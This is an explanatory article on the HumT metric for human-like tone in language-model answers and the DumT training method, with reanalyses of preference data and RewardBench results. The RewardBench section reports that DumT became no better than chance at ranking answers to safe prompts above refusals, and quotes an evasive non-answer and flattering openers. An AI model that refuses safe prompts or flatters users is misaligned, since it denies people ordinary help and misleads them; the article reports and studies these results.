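# HumT and DumT: measuring and reducing human-like language in AI models

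## How HumT scores the human-like tone of a text

HumT is a score for how human-like a text sounds. DumT is a way of training a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write answers that score lower on HumT. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), of Stanford University, introduced both in *HUMT DUMT*. They released the paper in February 2025 and presented it that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on computing with human language. They wanted to know whether language models should sound like people at all. Much earlier work on chat models had assumed that users like models that do. To test this assumption, the researchers needed a score that a computer could calculate for hundreds of thousands of answers.

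The paper's title refers to the "Humpty Dumpty syndrome", Shneiderman's term for the habit of describing technology in words that give it human qualities, which he criticized in *A nonanthropomorphic style guide* (1993). According to Cheng and colleagues, he objected that such language can mislead and confuse users and undermine their sense of their own humanity. As an example, they contrast a program whose welcome screen opens with "This is a multiple choice exercise." with one that opens with "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions."

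HumT measures human-like tone, which is how much a text reads as if a particular person said it. This tone is a property of the text. It differs from anthropomorphism, in which a reader attributes human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. For example, a chatty greeting may or may not lead someone to think of a program as a companion.

Later research cited by Cheng and colleagues links anthropomorphism of language models to several harms. People may rely too much on a model's answers, become emotionally dependent on it, or tell it private things. An assistant with a feminine name and a subservient role can also reinforce stereotypes about women. The paper's own experiments do not measure any of these harms directly.

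Human-like tone is difficult to measure because people produce all language, yet "I love you!" sounds more human than "2 + 2 = 4". Earlier researchers had mostly studied single features, such as the pronoun "I" or phrases like "happy to help". These features tend to occur together and are hard to separate, so Cheng and colleagues looked for one number that would cover them all.

### Probabilities and preferences

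A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that do come next gives the model's probability for the whole text. This product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers usually take its logarithm and compare two such values instead of interpreting one alone. Because the model learned its probabilities from a huge amount of writing, they carry information about what kind of speaker tends to say what, and HumT depends on that information.

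The work also requires a preference dataset, which is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. By scoring the tone of each answer, a researcher can check whether the preferred answers sound more or less human than the others. DumT uses the same records for training.

### AnthroScore, the forerunner

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) had already used pronouns in *AnthroScore* to measure anthropomorphism, meaning how far a sentence treats a named thing, such as "the model" or "the algorithm", as a person. They hid the name and used RoBERTa, a model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, to estimate how probable each pronoun was in the gap. They then divided the total probability of the human pronouns ("he", "she" and so on) by that of the non-human ones ("it") and took the logarithm. A score of 0 means that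 the two kinds are equally probable, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as probable as a non-human one.

The idea came from earlier work on dehumanizing language, the reverse of anthropomorphism, which had used the same kind of model to detect text that portrays people as things. The method also relies on the English convention of reserving "he" and "she" for living beings and using "it" mostly for objects.

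In the Stanford lecture *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*, Cheng gives an example from each end of the scale. "Our approach delivers forecast improvements over a competitive benchmark" scores −5.5. A sentence that begins "Large language models don't actually think" scores 1.9, although it denies that the models think. The score reflects how the surrounding words frame the thing described, and people seldom deny that something thinks unless someone might believe it does.

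To check the method, two authors labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. After two rounds, their labels had a kappa of 0.87, which is close agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. Cheng and colleagues then ran AnthroScore on the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers and found anthropomorphism had risen since 2007.

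AnthroScore is of little use for scoring a chatbot's answer, though, because it works by hiding a named thing in the text, and an answer like "Happy to help!" names nothing. An answer has to be scored on who seems to be speaking.

### The formula

HumT therefore moves the pronoun outside the text. It compares how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said". For a text *s*, the formula that Cheng and colleagues print comes to this:

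$$\text{HumT}(s)=\log\frac{\bar{p}(\text{He said } s')+\bar{p}(\text{She said } s')}{\bar{p}(\text{It said } s')}$$

Here $s'$ is the first 300 characters of the text, and $\bar{p}$ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the opening phrase and the text together, averaged over 100 runs to even out noise. The logarithm is natural. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it predicts text from left to right. Cheng and colleagues cut each text at 300 characters to avoid problems with splitting it into tokens, and they consider that long enough to show the implied speaker.

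The paper describes GPT-2 as much larger and more powerful than the models behind earlier metrics of this kind. Whether that is true depends on the version of GPT-2 used, and the paper does not give its size. GPT-2 came in four sizes, the smallest with about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The version of RoBERTa behind AnthroScore, an earlier metric, has 125 million.

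As an invented example, suppose that GPT-2 gives a short reply a probability of 2.6 in a million after "He said", 2.8 in a million after "She said" and 2.5 in a million after "It said". The average for the two human subjects is 2.7 in a million, which is 1.08 times the probability after "It said". The score is the natural logarithm of 1.08, or about 0.08. It would be negative if the reply were more probable after "It said" than the average for the two human subjects.

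Among real answers from language models, "I'd like to eat healthy", "You can call me Claude" and "I think pro-lifers are misguided" score above zero. An answer that begins "Here is a simple ABAP program" (ABAP is a programming language for business software) scores below zero, as does a bare line of Python code. In the lecture, Cheng adds two answers about having a body. "I can imagine how uplifting and comforting that feeling must be!" scores high, while an answer stating that generative language models have no physical form scores low.

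"It said" is an odd way to represent a machine, because in ordinary English prose the phrase mostly introduces the words of a company, a ministry, a letter or a sign. HumT therefore contrasts a person's speech with the language of an institution or a document, more than with that of a robot. This is close to the stated aim of Cheng and colleagues, who want to contrast a specific individual with a more general or abstract source. They connect this contrast to the work of the linguist Douglas Biber, who distinguished speech, which is more intimate and emotional, from more impersonal writing.

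The researchers also tried more literal speakers, including "human", "robot", "AI", "book" and "the wise one". Scores based on these words correlated very weakly with HumT (about −0.08) and depended too much on each word's connotations. For example, a text about robots is presumably more probable after "The robot said", whatever its tone.

### SocioT

The same formula works with any two sets of opening phrases. Four such variants, together called SocioT, score social closeness, warmth, femininity and status. Cheng and colleagues chose these qualities because earlier writers had linked them to the harms of anthropomorphism. HumT correlates positively with the first three and negatively with status.

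| Score | Phrases that raise it | Phrases that lower it | A high scorer | A low scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumT | He / She said | It said | "You can call me Claude." | "Here is a simple ABAP program..." |
| Social closeness | My friend / partner / girlfriend / boyfriend / husband / wife said | The stranger said | "Thank you for sharing that." | "A capybara is an animal that lives in the Americas" |
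| Warmth | The friend / lover / mentor / idol said | The stranger / enemy / examiner / dictator said | "Hello! I love you too." | "This election used FPTP." |
| Femininity | She said | He said | "Hello! How can I help you?" | "The Korean War broke out on June 25, 1950." |
| Status | He commanded / proclaimed / demanded | He pleaded / mentioned / asked | "Cook the turkey and other foods in advance." | "What is cryptography?" |

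To find the phrases for closeness and warmth, Cheng and colleagues had another model, BERT, fill in the blank in "___ said" before a large number of chatbot answers, and looked at the 200 most frequent speakers. Many were occupations, which reflected the answer's topic rather than its tone. They kept speakers that were common and, for warmth, matched in topic, such as "idol" and "dictator". This approach did not work for status, even with such filtering, so they took pairs of verbs from an existing list of high-power and low-power verbs. Removing single phrases or pairs of phrases did not change their results.

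The table also shows how rough these scores are. "What is cryptography?" scores low in status because it is a question, and questions fit "He asked", but a reader may not think less of the speaker for asking it.

### A gap between the printed formula and the published scores

The formula as printed does not fit the numbers in the paper. It divides the sum of the probabilities for "He said" and "She said" by the probability for "It said", so a text equally probable after all three phrases would score ln 2, about 0.69, instead of 0. The invented reply above would score 0.77 instead of 0.08. But the average scores that Cheng and colleagues publish for preference datasets are all below about 0.15, and they interpret a score of 0.08 as meaning 1.08 times as likely to seem human. The mismatch is clearer for social closeness, which has six phrases in the numerator and one in the denominator. This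 would raise every score by ln 6, about 1.79, but the published averages for one large dataset are within about 0.1 of zero.

The actual computation, then, almost certainly averages over the phrases instead of adding them. In the lecture, Cheng writes the ratio with one phrase on each side, "She said" over "It said", which has the same effect on the zero point. The slip adds ln 2 to every score, so the difference between two answers' scores stays the same. It matters only where zero is the dividing line between human-like text and other text.

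A more serious puzzle is that the log probabilities seem too close to zero for texts of this length. A 300-character passage has roughly 60 to 75 tokens, so the logarithm of its full probability would normally be in the negative hundreds, but the axes in Cheng and colleagues' plot of these logarithms run only from about −10 to 0. The natural explanation is that the computation averages over tokens, as standard language-model software does by default. This is an inference from the plot, since the method section doesn't mention averaging.

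If the score is an average over tokens, 0.08 means that each token is on average about 1.08 times as probable after an opening with a human subject, such as "She said". Over 60 tokens, that compounds to a factor of about 120. The paper's phrase "1.08 times more likely to seem human" would then describe a typical token rather than the whole answer. Averaging should also give short answers more extreme scores, because the opening phrase affects the next few words most and later words less. Cutting answers at 300 characters limits this effect by scoring all longer answers on the same length of text, but a very short reply would still tend to score further from zero than a full paragraph.

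The 100 repetitions are odd too, because a trained model with fixed settings gives the same string the same probability every time, apart from rounding. The runs would differ if a source of randomness were left on, such as dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Cheng and colleagues mention noise but don't name its source. Anyone who wants to reuse HumT should check all three points in the code that the paper links to before drawing much from the size of a score.

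### Checks against human judgment

The scores can be compared with people's judgments. Four students each labelled 600 texts. For each of the five scores, they judged 60 answers from language models and 60 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, deciding whether each text came from a human-like source, a warm one, and so on. Their agreement was substantial on human-like tone and social closeness (a kappa above 0.6 in both samples) and at least moderate on warmth and femininity (above 0.4). On status, it was at least moderate for the models' answers but only fair for the web text.

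Cheng and colleagues then took the majority label for each text and ran two tests. In the first, texts with a positive label had higher averages than the rest on all five scores, with p < 0.001 in every case except status in chatbot answers, where p < 0.01. In the second, the sign of the score was significantly associated with the label for all five, with the weakest result again for status (p = 0.014).

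These results show that the scores track human labels on average, but the paper doesn't report how often HumT gets a single text right. A rough estimate can be made from the paper's sample-size calculation, where the smallest gap between positive and negative texts, across the five scores, is 0.78 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a random positive text outscores a random negative one about 71 percent of the time. HumT may well do better, since 0.78 is the minimum. Still, an average over thousands of answers is safer to trust than the score of one, although Cheng and colleagues also suggest using the metric on single outputs.

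The choice of annotators is a weakness. All four knew the project because they were working on closely related research. Cheng and colleagues regard this as useful context, because they wanted to capture dominant social perceptions rather than each rater's personal view. But people who know what a metric should pick up may label texts the way the metric would, so agreement among four strangers would have been better evidence. The sample was also stratified to cover the range of scores, which makes differences easier to find than among ordinary answers, most of which score close to zero.

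Another check compared HumT scores across sources of text. Answers that people wrote scored higher than language models' answers to the same prompts, by 4 percent in one collection and 1 percent in another. Web text scored lower than the models' answers, even though people wrote most of the web, so HumT does not detect human authorship. An encyclopedia entry, for example, scores low although a person wrote it. Cheng and colleagues infer that models pick up their human-like tone in the later stages of training, when developers turn them into assistants, rather than from the web text they learn from first.

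To see which words drive the scores, the researchers compared the top quarter of texts with the bottom quarter using LIWC-22, a program that counts words in psychologically meaningful categories. Texts with high HumT scores had more pronouns (especially "I"), verbs and words that express warmth. Those with low scores had more analytical language, numbers, long words and long sentences, and a higher word count. These differences match most people's idea of a conversational tone. The difference in word count may partly reflect the length effect described above, though chatty remarks also tend to be short.

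### Limits that the authors state

HumT measures only tone. People may find a model human-like because it can solve a hard reasoning problem, but HumT would not measure that. What counts as human-like also varies between cultures and changes over time. In the lecture, Cheng quotes a participant in another study who did not find the short, friendly opening of many AI answers especially human-like, because so many AI systems produce one.

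The analysis uses only English text, and GPT-2 was trained mainly on American English, so the scores reflect the norms of Western, educated and wealthy societies. Cheng and colleagues think the method would be easy to adapt to other cultures. Adapting it to other languages would take more than translating the phrases, because many languages distinguish living from lifeless things by means other than "he", "she" and "it", and some don't make the distinction in their pronouns at all.

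They also warn against judging people by the HumT scores of their writing. Ideas of what sounds "human" have often excluded people who speak differently, and scholars of disability have challenged the popular notion of human-like speech that HumT relies on. Cheng and colleagues intend the metric for measuring patterns across many texts, especially those that language models produce.

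## What preference data showed about human-like answers

To test whether users want human-like language, Cheng and colleagues compared the HumT scores of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts in five existing preference datasets, which together contain more than 400,000 examples. A higher score means more human-like language. In all five datasets, the preferred answers scored lower on average.

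Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain the result. But the datasets differ a good deal in who wrote the answers and who judged them.

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Who chose between them | HumT gap (preferred against rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | More than 20 language models | About 1,500 participants across 75 countries | −4% |
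| LMSys | More than 20 language models | Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website (14,000 IP addresses) | −1% |
| HH-RLHF | Models from the AI company Anthropic | Paid crowdworkers | −1% |
| SHP | Reddit users | Reddit users, by voting | −2% |
| UltraFeedback | Various language models | GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI | −1% |

Only PRISM, LMSys and HH-RLHF record people's judgments of a model's answers. The SHP answers are Reddit comments written by people, so the gap in that dataset reflects what Reddit readers like in each other's writing. In UltraFeedback, a language model judged the answers. The claim that users prefer less human-like answers from language models therefore rests on three datasets, and in two of them the gap is about 1 percent.

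### How large the gaps are

The percentages come from average scores. In PRISM, the preferred answers average about 0.04 and the rejected ones about 0.08. HumT is a logarithm, so the first step is to undo it:

$$e^{0.04}\approx 1.04,\qquad e^{0.08}\approx 1.08,\qquad \frac{1.04-1.08}{1.08}\approx -0.04$$

The preferred answers are thus about 4 percent less human-like, meaning that GPT-2's relative probability for a human speaker is 4 percent lower. Cheng and colleagues swap the two scores in the sentence explaining this calculation, giving 0.08 for the preferred answers, but their chart and conclusion are consistent only with the order given here.

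A gap of 4 percent is a difference in scores, not in how often users chose the plainer answer. Estimating how often they did requires knowing how widely the scores vary, which Cheng and colleagues do not report for these datasets. However, the margins of error they report for some models they trained imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 to 0.08 across answers. If scores in the preference datasets vary by a similar amount and follow a bell curve, a gap of 1 percent means that users preferred the less human-like answer in about 54 or 55 of every 100 pairs. For PRISM, the figure would be about two in three. The scores probably vary more than this because many different models wrote the answers, and that would bring both figures closer to an even split.

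All five gaps are statistically significant, but with samples this large (up to 100,000 texts per dataset), even a tiny difference will be significant.

### Variation by topic and by person

Cheng and colleagues also compared topics within PRISM. In conversations about religion, relationships, elections, pop culture and careers, the preferred answers scored 3 to 5 percent lower on human-likeness, with the largest gap on elections. For greetings, the preferred answers scored 3 percent higher, but this difference is not statistically significant, so the paper's later remark that people prefer human-likeness in greetings is stronger than its evidence.

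The researchers used a program to sort the LMSys prompts into ten topics. Answers about life advice and creative writing sounded more human overall than answers about coding or technology. Within nine of the ten topics, the preferred answers scored significantly lower for human-likeness, by about 1 percent in each. The exception was mathematics, where the gap was close to zero and not significant.

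PRISM has the largest overall gap, which Cheng and colleagues connect to its many prompts about contested values. They suggest that users particularly dislike a model that asserts its own opinion on such topics. The breakdown by topic does not fit this explanation well. PRISM's gap for pop culture is 4 percent, almost as large as its gap for elections, while in LMSys the gaps for pop culture and politics are both about 1 percent. The gap depends more on the dataset than on the topic, so the cause is probably how the PRISM team chose its models or participants.

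The researchers found no significant differences in PRISM participants' preferences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. But with 1,500 people split into groups, a small difference could easily go unnoticed.

### Human, model and web text

Models' answers score lower on HumT than people's answers to the same prompts, but about 1 percent higher than web text. Cheng and colleagues attribute the human-like tone to the later training that turns a model into an assistant, because of the difference from web text. This is plausible, but the comparison does not test it directly. A chatbot's answers are replies, unlike most web pages, and replies tend to sound more personal whoever writes them. A better test would score one model's answers to the same prompts before and after the later training.

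Later training usually includes a stage in which developers reward the kind of answer that people prefer, and HH-RLHF is a dataset for that purpose. If preferred answers score slightly lower on HumT, this stage should make a model sound slightly less human. A model's human-like tone would then have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the example conversations that developers use to teach it how an assistant talks.

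### Closeness, warmth, femininity and low status

The paper's other main result is that HumT correlates with SocioT, a family of scores for social qualities. Across the models' answers, HumT has a correlation of 0.87 with social closeness, −0.80 with status, 0.47 with femininity and 0.45 with warmth. (A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.) The correlations with closeness and status are strong in every preference dataset, while the correlation with warmth varies more, from 0.25 in UltraFeedback to 0.45 in HH-RLHF. All four are weaker in web text, where the correlation with closeness is 0.59. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the pattern is stronger in chatbots' answers because developers design chatbots to be friendly, so the answers are seldom personal but cold.

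The researchers infer several harms from these correlations. They argue that a model has no feelings, so language that implies closeness or warmth is insincere and may lead people to trust the model too much. Such language may also make people doubt the sincerity of others who use the same words. Because human-like answers sound feminine and low in status, they may reinforce the stereotype that women are subservient.

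Each step in this argument may be right, but the correlations support only the first, that these qualities occur together in text. HumT and SocioT both use GPT-2's probabilities for the same 300 characters after different opening phrases. Anything that affects those probabilities in general, such as the length of a text or the number of times "I" appears, can change several scores at once. The femininity score also uses the same two phrases, "She said" and "He said", that make up the human side of HumT. More importantly, none of the scores measure how readers respond. Showing that a human-like tone causes overtrust would require varying the tone and measuring how much people trust the answers.

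Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect on readers when they reanalyzed an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which a language model tried to argue people out of conspiracy theories. The model's more convincing answers were less warm, feminine and intimate than its unconvincing ones, but their HumT scores did not differ significantly. But in a set of persuasive arguments that Anthropic collected, arguments written by people scored higher on HumT than those written by models and were also more persuasive on average.

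### Whether tone explains the choices

These datasets were not designed to isolate tone, which is a more basic problem for the finding about preferences. The two answers in a pair usually come from different models, and they differ in accuracy, length and completeness as well as style. A person may therefore pick the less human-like answer for reasons unrelated to how human it sounds.

Several examples from Cheng and colleagues show this. One user asks how to make code asynchronous, so that it can run without holding up other tasks. The rejected answer, from the small model LLaMA-13B, is "No problem, I can help you with that!" The preferred one, from an early version of Anthropic's Claude, lists ways to do it. Another user wants to animate something on a web page. The rejected answer, from Falcon-40B, asks for more context, while the preferred one, from GPT-4, explains how to do it. When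 a user asks about legalizing weed, the rejected answer rambles about feeling nostalgic for Colorado, and the preferred one gives an overview of the debate. In all three pairs, the answer with the lower score is also the only one that does what the user asked.

People can prefer an answer for its quality even when neither option is chatty. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes its running example from PRISM, where a participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and weaker model, answered only "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, and its accuracy is enough to explain the choice.

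Differences in tone between models could also produce a gap. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers score about 1 percent lower on HumT than Claude 2.1's, a difference as large as the gap in three of the five preference datasets. If users picked GPT-4 more often because it made fewer mistakes, the preferred answers would score lower even if no user cared about tone. Length could have a similar effect, because texts with low HumT scores tend to be longer and people often prefer longer answers. The researchers did not control for length.

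"HumT and DumT" acknowledges part of this problem, noting that the datasets were not designed to test human-likeness. It takes the result to mean that whatever makes people prefer an answer, such as quality or clarity, tends to go with a less human-like tone. It also argues that some of these qualities are difficult to separate from tone. Casual phrases and filler words, for example, reduce the information per word, and a model can hardly claim to share a user's feelings without misleading someone.

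This reply works when an answer opens with a compliment and then answers the question, because the compliment is both the human-like part and the unnecessary part, but it doesn't work when the answer is only a pleasantry. A model can say "Happy to help!" and then solve the problem, so a fair test would compare that answer with the same solution without the greeting. A HumT score doesn't show whether a solution appears after the first 300 characters.

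Cheng and colleagues made their claim about user preferences more cautious between versions of the paper. The abstract of the first preprint, from February 2025, says that "users prefer less human-like outputs from LLMs". The version they presented at the ACL conference in July adds "in many contexts", though its introduction still says without qualification that users prefer less human-like language. They also softened their hypothesis about harm. In the preprint, they hypothesized that human-like tone reinforces harmful social constructs, and in the later version that it correlates with perceptions that may be harmful. They report in both versions that less human-like answers are denser in information, but only in the later one do they argue that low information density is hard to separate from human-likeness.

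### A reanalysis with length held constant

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analyzed much of the same data with some of these problems removed. They dropped questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might decide those choices. They then used a program to search each dataset for recurring differences between paired answers. To compare datasets, they used a language model to mark which answer showed more of a given feature in 10,000 random pairs from each. They estimated how much that feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count constant.

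The results for informal style conflict between datasets. Participants in PRISM and the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF tended to reject answers with an informal tone (jokes, exclamations and emojis). In PRISM, this was the strongest effect of any feature compared. But Reddit users liked informality, and visitors to Chatbot Arena, the website behind LMSys, liked it strongly. In a separate analysis of the Reddit data, slang and colloquial language raised an answer's chance of being preferred by 7 percentage points.

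Two of the sources in which Cheng and colleagues found a preference for lower HumT show a preference for informal style here. Both findings can be true, because informality is not the same as human-like tone and the Chatbot Arena data come from a different sample. But length and factual questions are obvious possible explanations for the difference, and a small effect could reverse a gap of 1 or 2 percent in HumT.

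The PRISM result holds up better in the reanalysis. A neutral, formal tone raised an answer's chance of winning by 9 points, while asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 and refusing to give any view on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. Such refusals usually contain the word "I", as in a rejected answer that Cheng and colleagues quote: "I do not have a definitive view on this complex issue." Part of PRISM's HumT gap may therefore come from people's dislike of evasive answers, which happen to be in the first person. Movva and colleagues caution that their features, too, correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

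### Experiments that change only the style

An experiment can avoid much of this by giving people the same model in different styles. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) did so in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat briefly with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis and informal language, varied its response speed, and showed warmth and empathy. The least human-like version was neutral and factual and had a robot icon.

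People wrote more messages to the human-like version, but the effect was fairly small (0.25 standard deviations). They did not trust it more. In a game where they could entrust points to the chatbot, they gave both versions almost the same amount on average. This counts against the simple version of the overtrust argument, at least for brief chats about subjects like food, where little depends on trust.

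Reactions also differed between countries. Brazilians became more engaged with the more human-like chatbot and reported more trust in it. Japanese participants reported less trust in the chatbot and less desire to use it again when it had the human-like design without the added warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory. In an earlier study of 1,100 people in ten countries, they asked whether people would like an AI more or less human-like than the one they had just talked to, and 76.2 percent said more.

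The strongest evidence on preference comes from a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that ranged from cold and formal to openly relationship-seeking. They made these versions by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, which let them vary the style by degree. A separate test with 297 people found that this barely affected the answers' coherence. Participants in the trial talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

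On average, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones. The 0.2-point difference in helpfulness was not significant. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with the preference datasets, because someone who asks a question and picks the better of two answers is probably judging how helpful the answers are more than how engaging or likeable they are.

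People in this trial liked a moderately relationship-seeking model best and reacted less well to the most extreme one. This suggests that whether users want human-like language depends on how much of it there is, even for one model. Besides tone, the relationship-seeking style included simulated emotions and claims of lived experience.

In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but that advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers usually train on, overstate how much people will like this style later.

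Their trial also measured some harms that Cheng and colleagues could only infer. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points), relied on the model somewhat more (by 2.7 points) and felt more comfortable telling it personal things (by 2.5 points). After a month, their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who talked to the cold versions.

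## How DumT trains a model to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues concluded from the preference datasets that a model could sound less human and still please its users. They designed DumT to train such a model. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, and relies on HumT only to choose the training examples.

### Direct preference optimization

The older way to train a model on preference data has two stages. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model by trial and error to write answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this in one stage, without a separate reward model.

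They start from a standard assumption about preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden reward, and the larger the difference between two rewards, the more likely a person is to prefer the answer with the higher one. For any set of rewards, mathematics also gives the ideal result of the older method: the starting model, with the probabilities of high-reward answers raised and those of low-reward answers lowered. Rafailov and colleagues turned this relationship around to express the reward in terms of the model:

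$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the starting model. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. $Z(x)$ is hard to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. This leaves a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

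$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta_{\text{preferred}}-\beta\Delta_{\text{other}}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio in the first formula, which is how much training has changed the log probability of an answer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both changes are 0, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the other answer by 15. The bracket is then 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have more influence on each training step. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

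The loss compares whole answers and doesn't include the reason someone preferred one of them. If the preferred answers are both plainer and more accurate, the model can learn either quality or both.

### The recipe

Cheng and colleagues began with PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys, three of their five preference datasets. They left out SHP because its prompts are not addressed to a language model, and HH-RLHF because most of its prompts are unsafe. After removing duplicates and unsafe material, they set aside a tenth of the data, 3,565 prompts, for testing. They then randomly sampled 500 pairs from the remaining data in which the preferred answer had the lower HumT score.

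The researchers then ran DPO on Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Training went through the 500 pairs ten times and took three hours on one graphics processor. A much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, also came to sound less human, but its answers were noticeably worse.

Llama 3 may have been trained on two of the three datasets, UltraFeedback and the LMSys conversations, because both date from 2023 and Llama 3 came out in April 2024. Cheng and colleagues mistakenly write that it came out before all three datasets and so had probably not been trained on them. Any overlap would affect all the versions they compare, so it matters little for the differences between them.

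One pair of answers from UltraFeedback illustrates the training data. A user asks for a cloud-init configuration, a file that lists what a new server should install when it first starts. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer begins "Here's a basic cloud-init configuration file" and explains what the file does. Llama-2-13b-chat's answer begins "greeting! I'll be happy to assist you", and soon mentions something it cannot do as "a responsible and honest assistant". GPT-4, the judge in UltraFeedback, preferred the first answer, which also has the lower HumT score, so the pair qualifies for training.

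DPO makes the base model more likely to write the first answer and less likely to write the second. This discourages the greeting, but it also teaches the model to supply the file instead of a disclaimer. DumT doesn't use HumT after selecting the pair.

### The control and a model trained the other way

To isolate the effect of selecting preference pairs by HumT score, Cheng and colleagues trained a control model on 500 random pairs. DumT scored significantly lower on HumT than both the base model and the control. The control also scored lower than the base model, so ordinary preference training produces part of the drop, and only the difference between DumT and the control can be attributed to selecting by HumT.

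The researchers suggest that the control sounds less human because the datasets favor lower HumT. That may be part of the reason, but the preference is slight in two of the three datasets. Another possible reason is that Llama 3 has an unusually chatty manner, with openings like "What a great question!", and that training on other models' answers weakens it.

A third model, MaxHumT, gives some support to this second explanation. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it to sound more human, yet in four of the eight versions, its average HumT score was no higher than the base model's. The score rose significantly only when they trained on pairs whose HumT scores differed by more than 0.2. It seems easier to push the base model away from a human-like tone than toward one.

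The absolute changes are small. The base model's average HumT score on the test prompts is only about 0.03, so lowering it to zero would make the model's answers about 3 percent less human-like on the scale the researchers use for preference datasets.

### Whether DumT preserves performance

According to the paper's abstract, DumT reduces human-like tone "while preserving model performance". The main evidence comes from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a model earns a point by ranking the better one higher. Guessing would score 0.50. Overall, the base model scored 0.65, the control 0.67 and DumT 0.70.

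These totals hide large changes in both directions. The table shows some of the subsets, with the scores as Cheng and colleagues print them.

| Subset | What the model should rank higher | Base | Control | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-easy | GPT-4 Turbo's answer over that of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| LLMBar-neighbor | An answer to the prompt over an answer to a similar prompt | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
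| HumanEvalPack, Python | Correct code over code with a bug | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Math-PRM | A correct solution over a model's flawed one | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Refusals-dangerous | A refusal over a dangerous answer | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| XSTest, should respond | An answer to a safe prompt over a refusal | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

By these figures, DumT ranks Alpaca's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's in 88 of 100 cases. It has become better at favoring refusals of dangerous requests, but it no longer does better than chance at favoring answers to safe prompts that contain alarming words.

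But the breakdown does not match the totals. Lambert and colleagues publish the size of each subset and the rules for combining the scores. With these, the full breakdown gives 0.65 for the base model, as reported, but 0.70 for the control and 0.67 for DumT. The paper has probably swapped either the two columns or the totals. If it swapped the columns, DumT scored 0.22 on AlpacaEval-easy and 0.74 on the safe prompts, which matches the base model's score on those prompts. If it swapped the totals, DumT did worse overall than the control. Either way, both trained models scored far below the base model on AlpacaEval-easy.

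Cheng and colleagues argue that scores on some subsets depend more on style than ability. In Math-PRM, "I" appears in 94 percent of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones, so a model could score well just by avoiding "I". In the Chat section, which includes AlpacaEval, the better answers have significantly higher HumT scores, which would put DumT at a disadvantage.

This explanation is convincing for Math-PRM but less so elsewhere. If the Chat section rewarded human-like tone, MaxHumT should do well there, but its versions scored between 0.24 and 0.54, against about 0.86 for the base model. The difficult LLMBar subsets also weaken the explanation, because DumT improved on most of them even though affirmations such as "Certainly!" appear in 25 percent of the correct answers and 11 percent of the incorrect ones.

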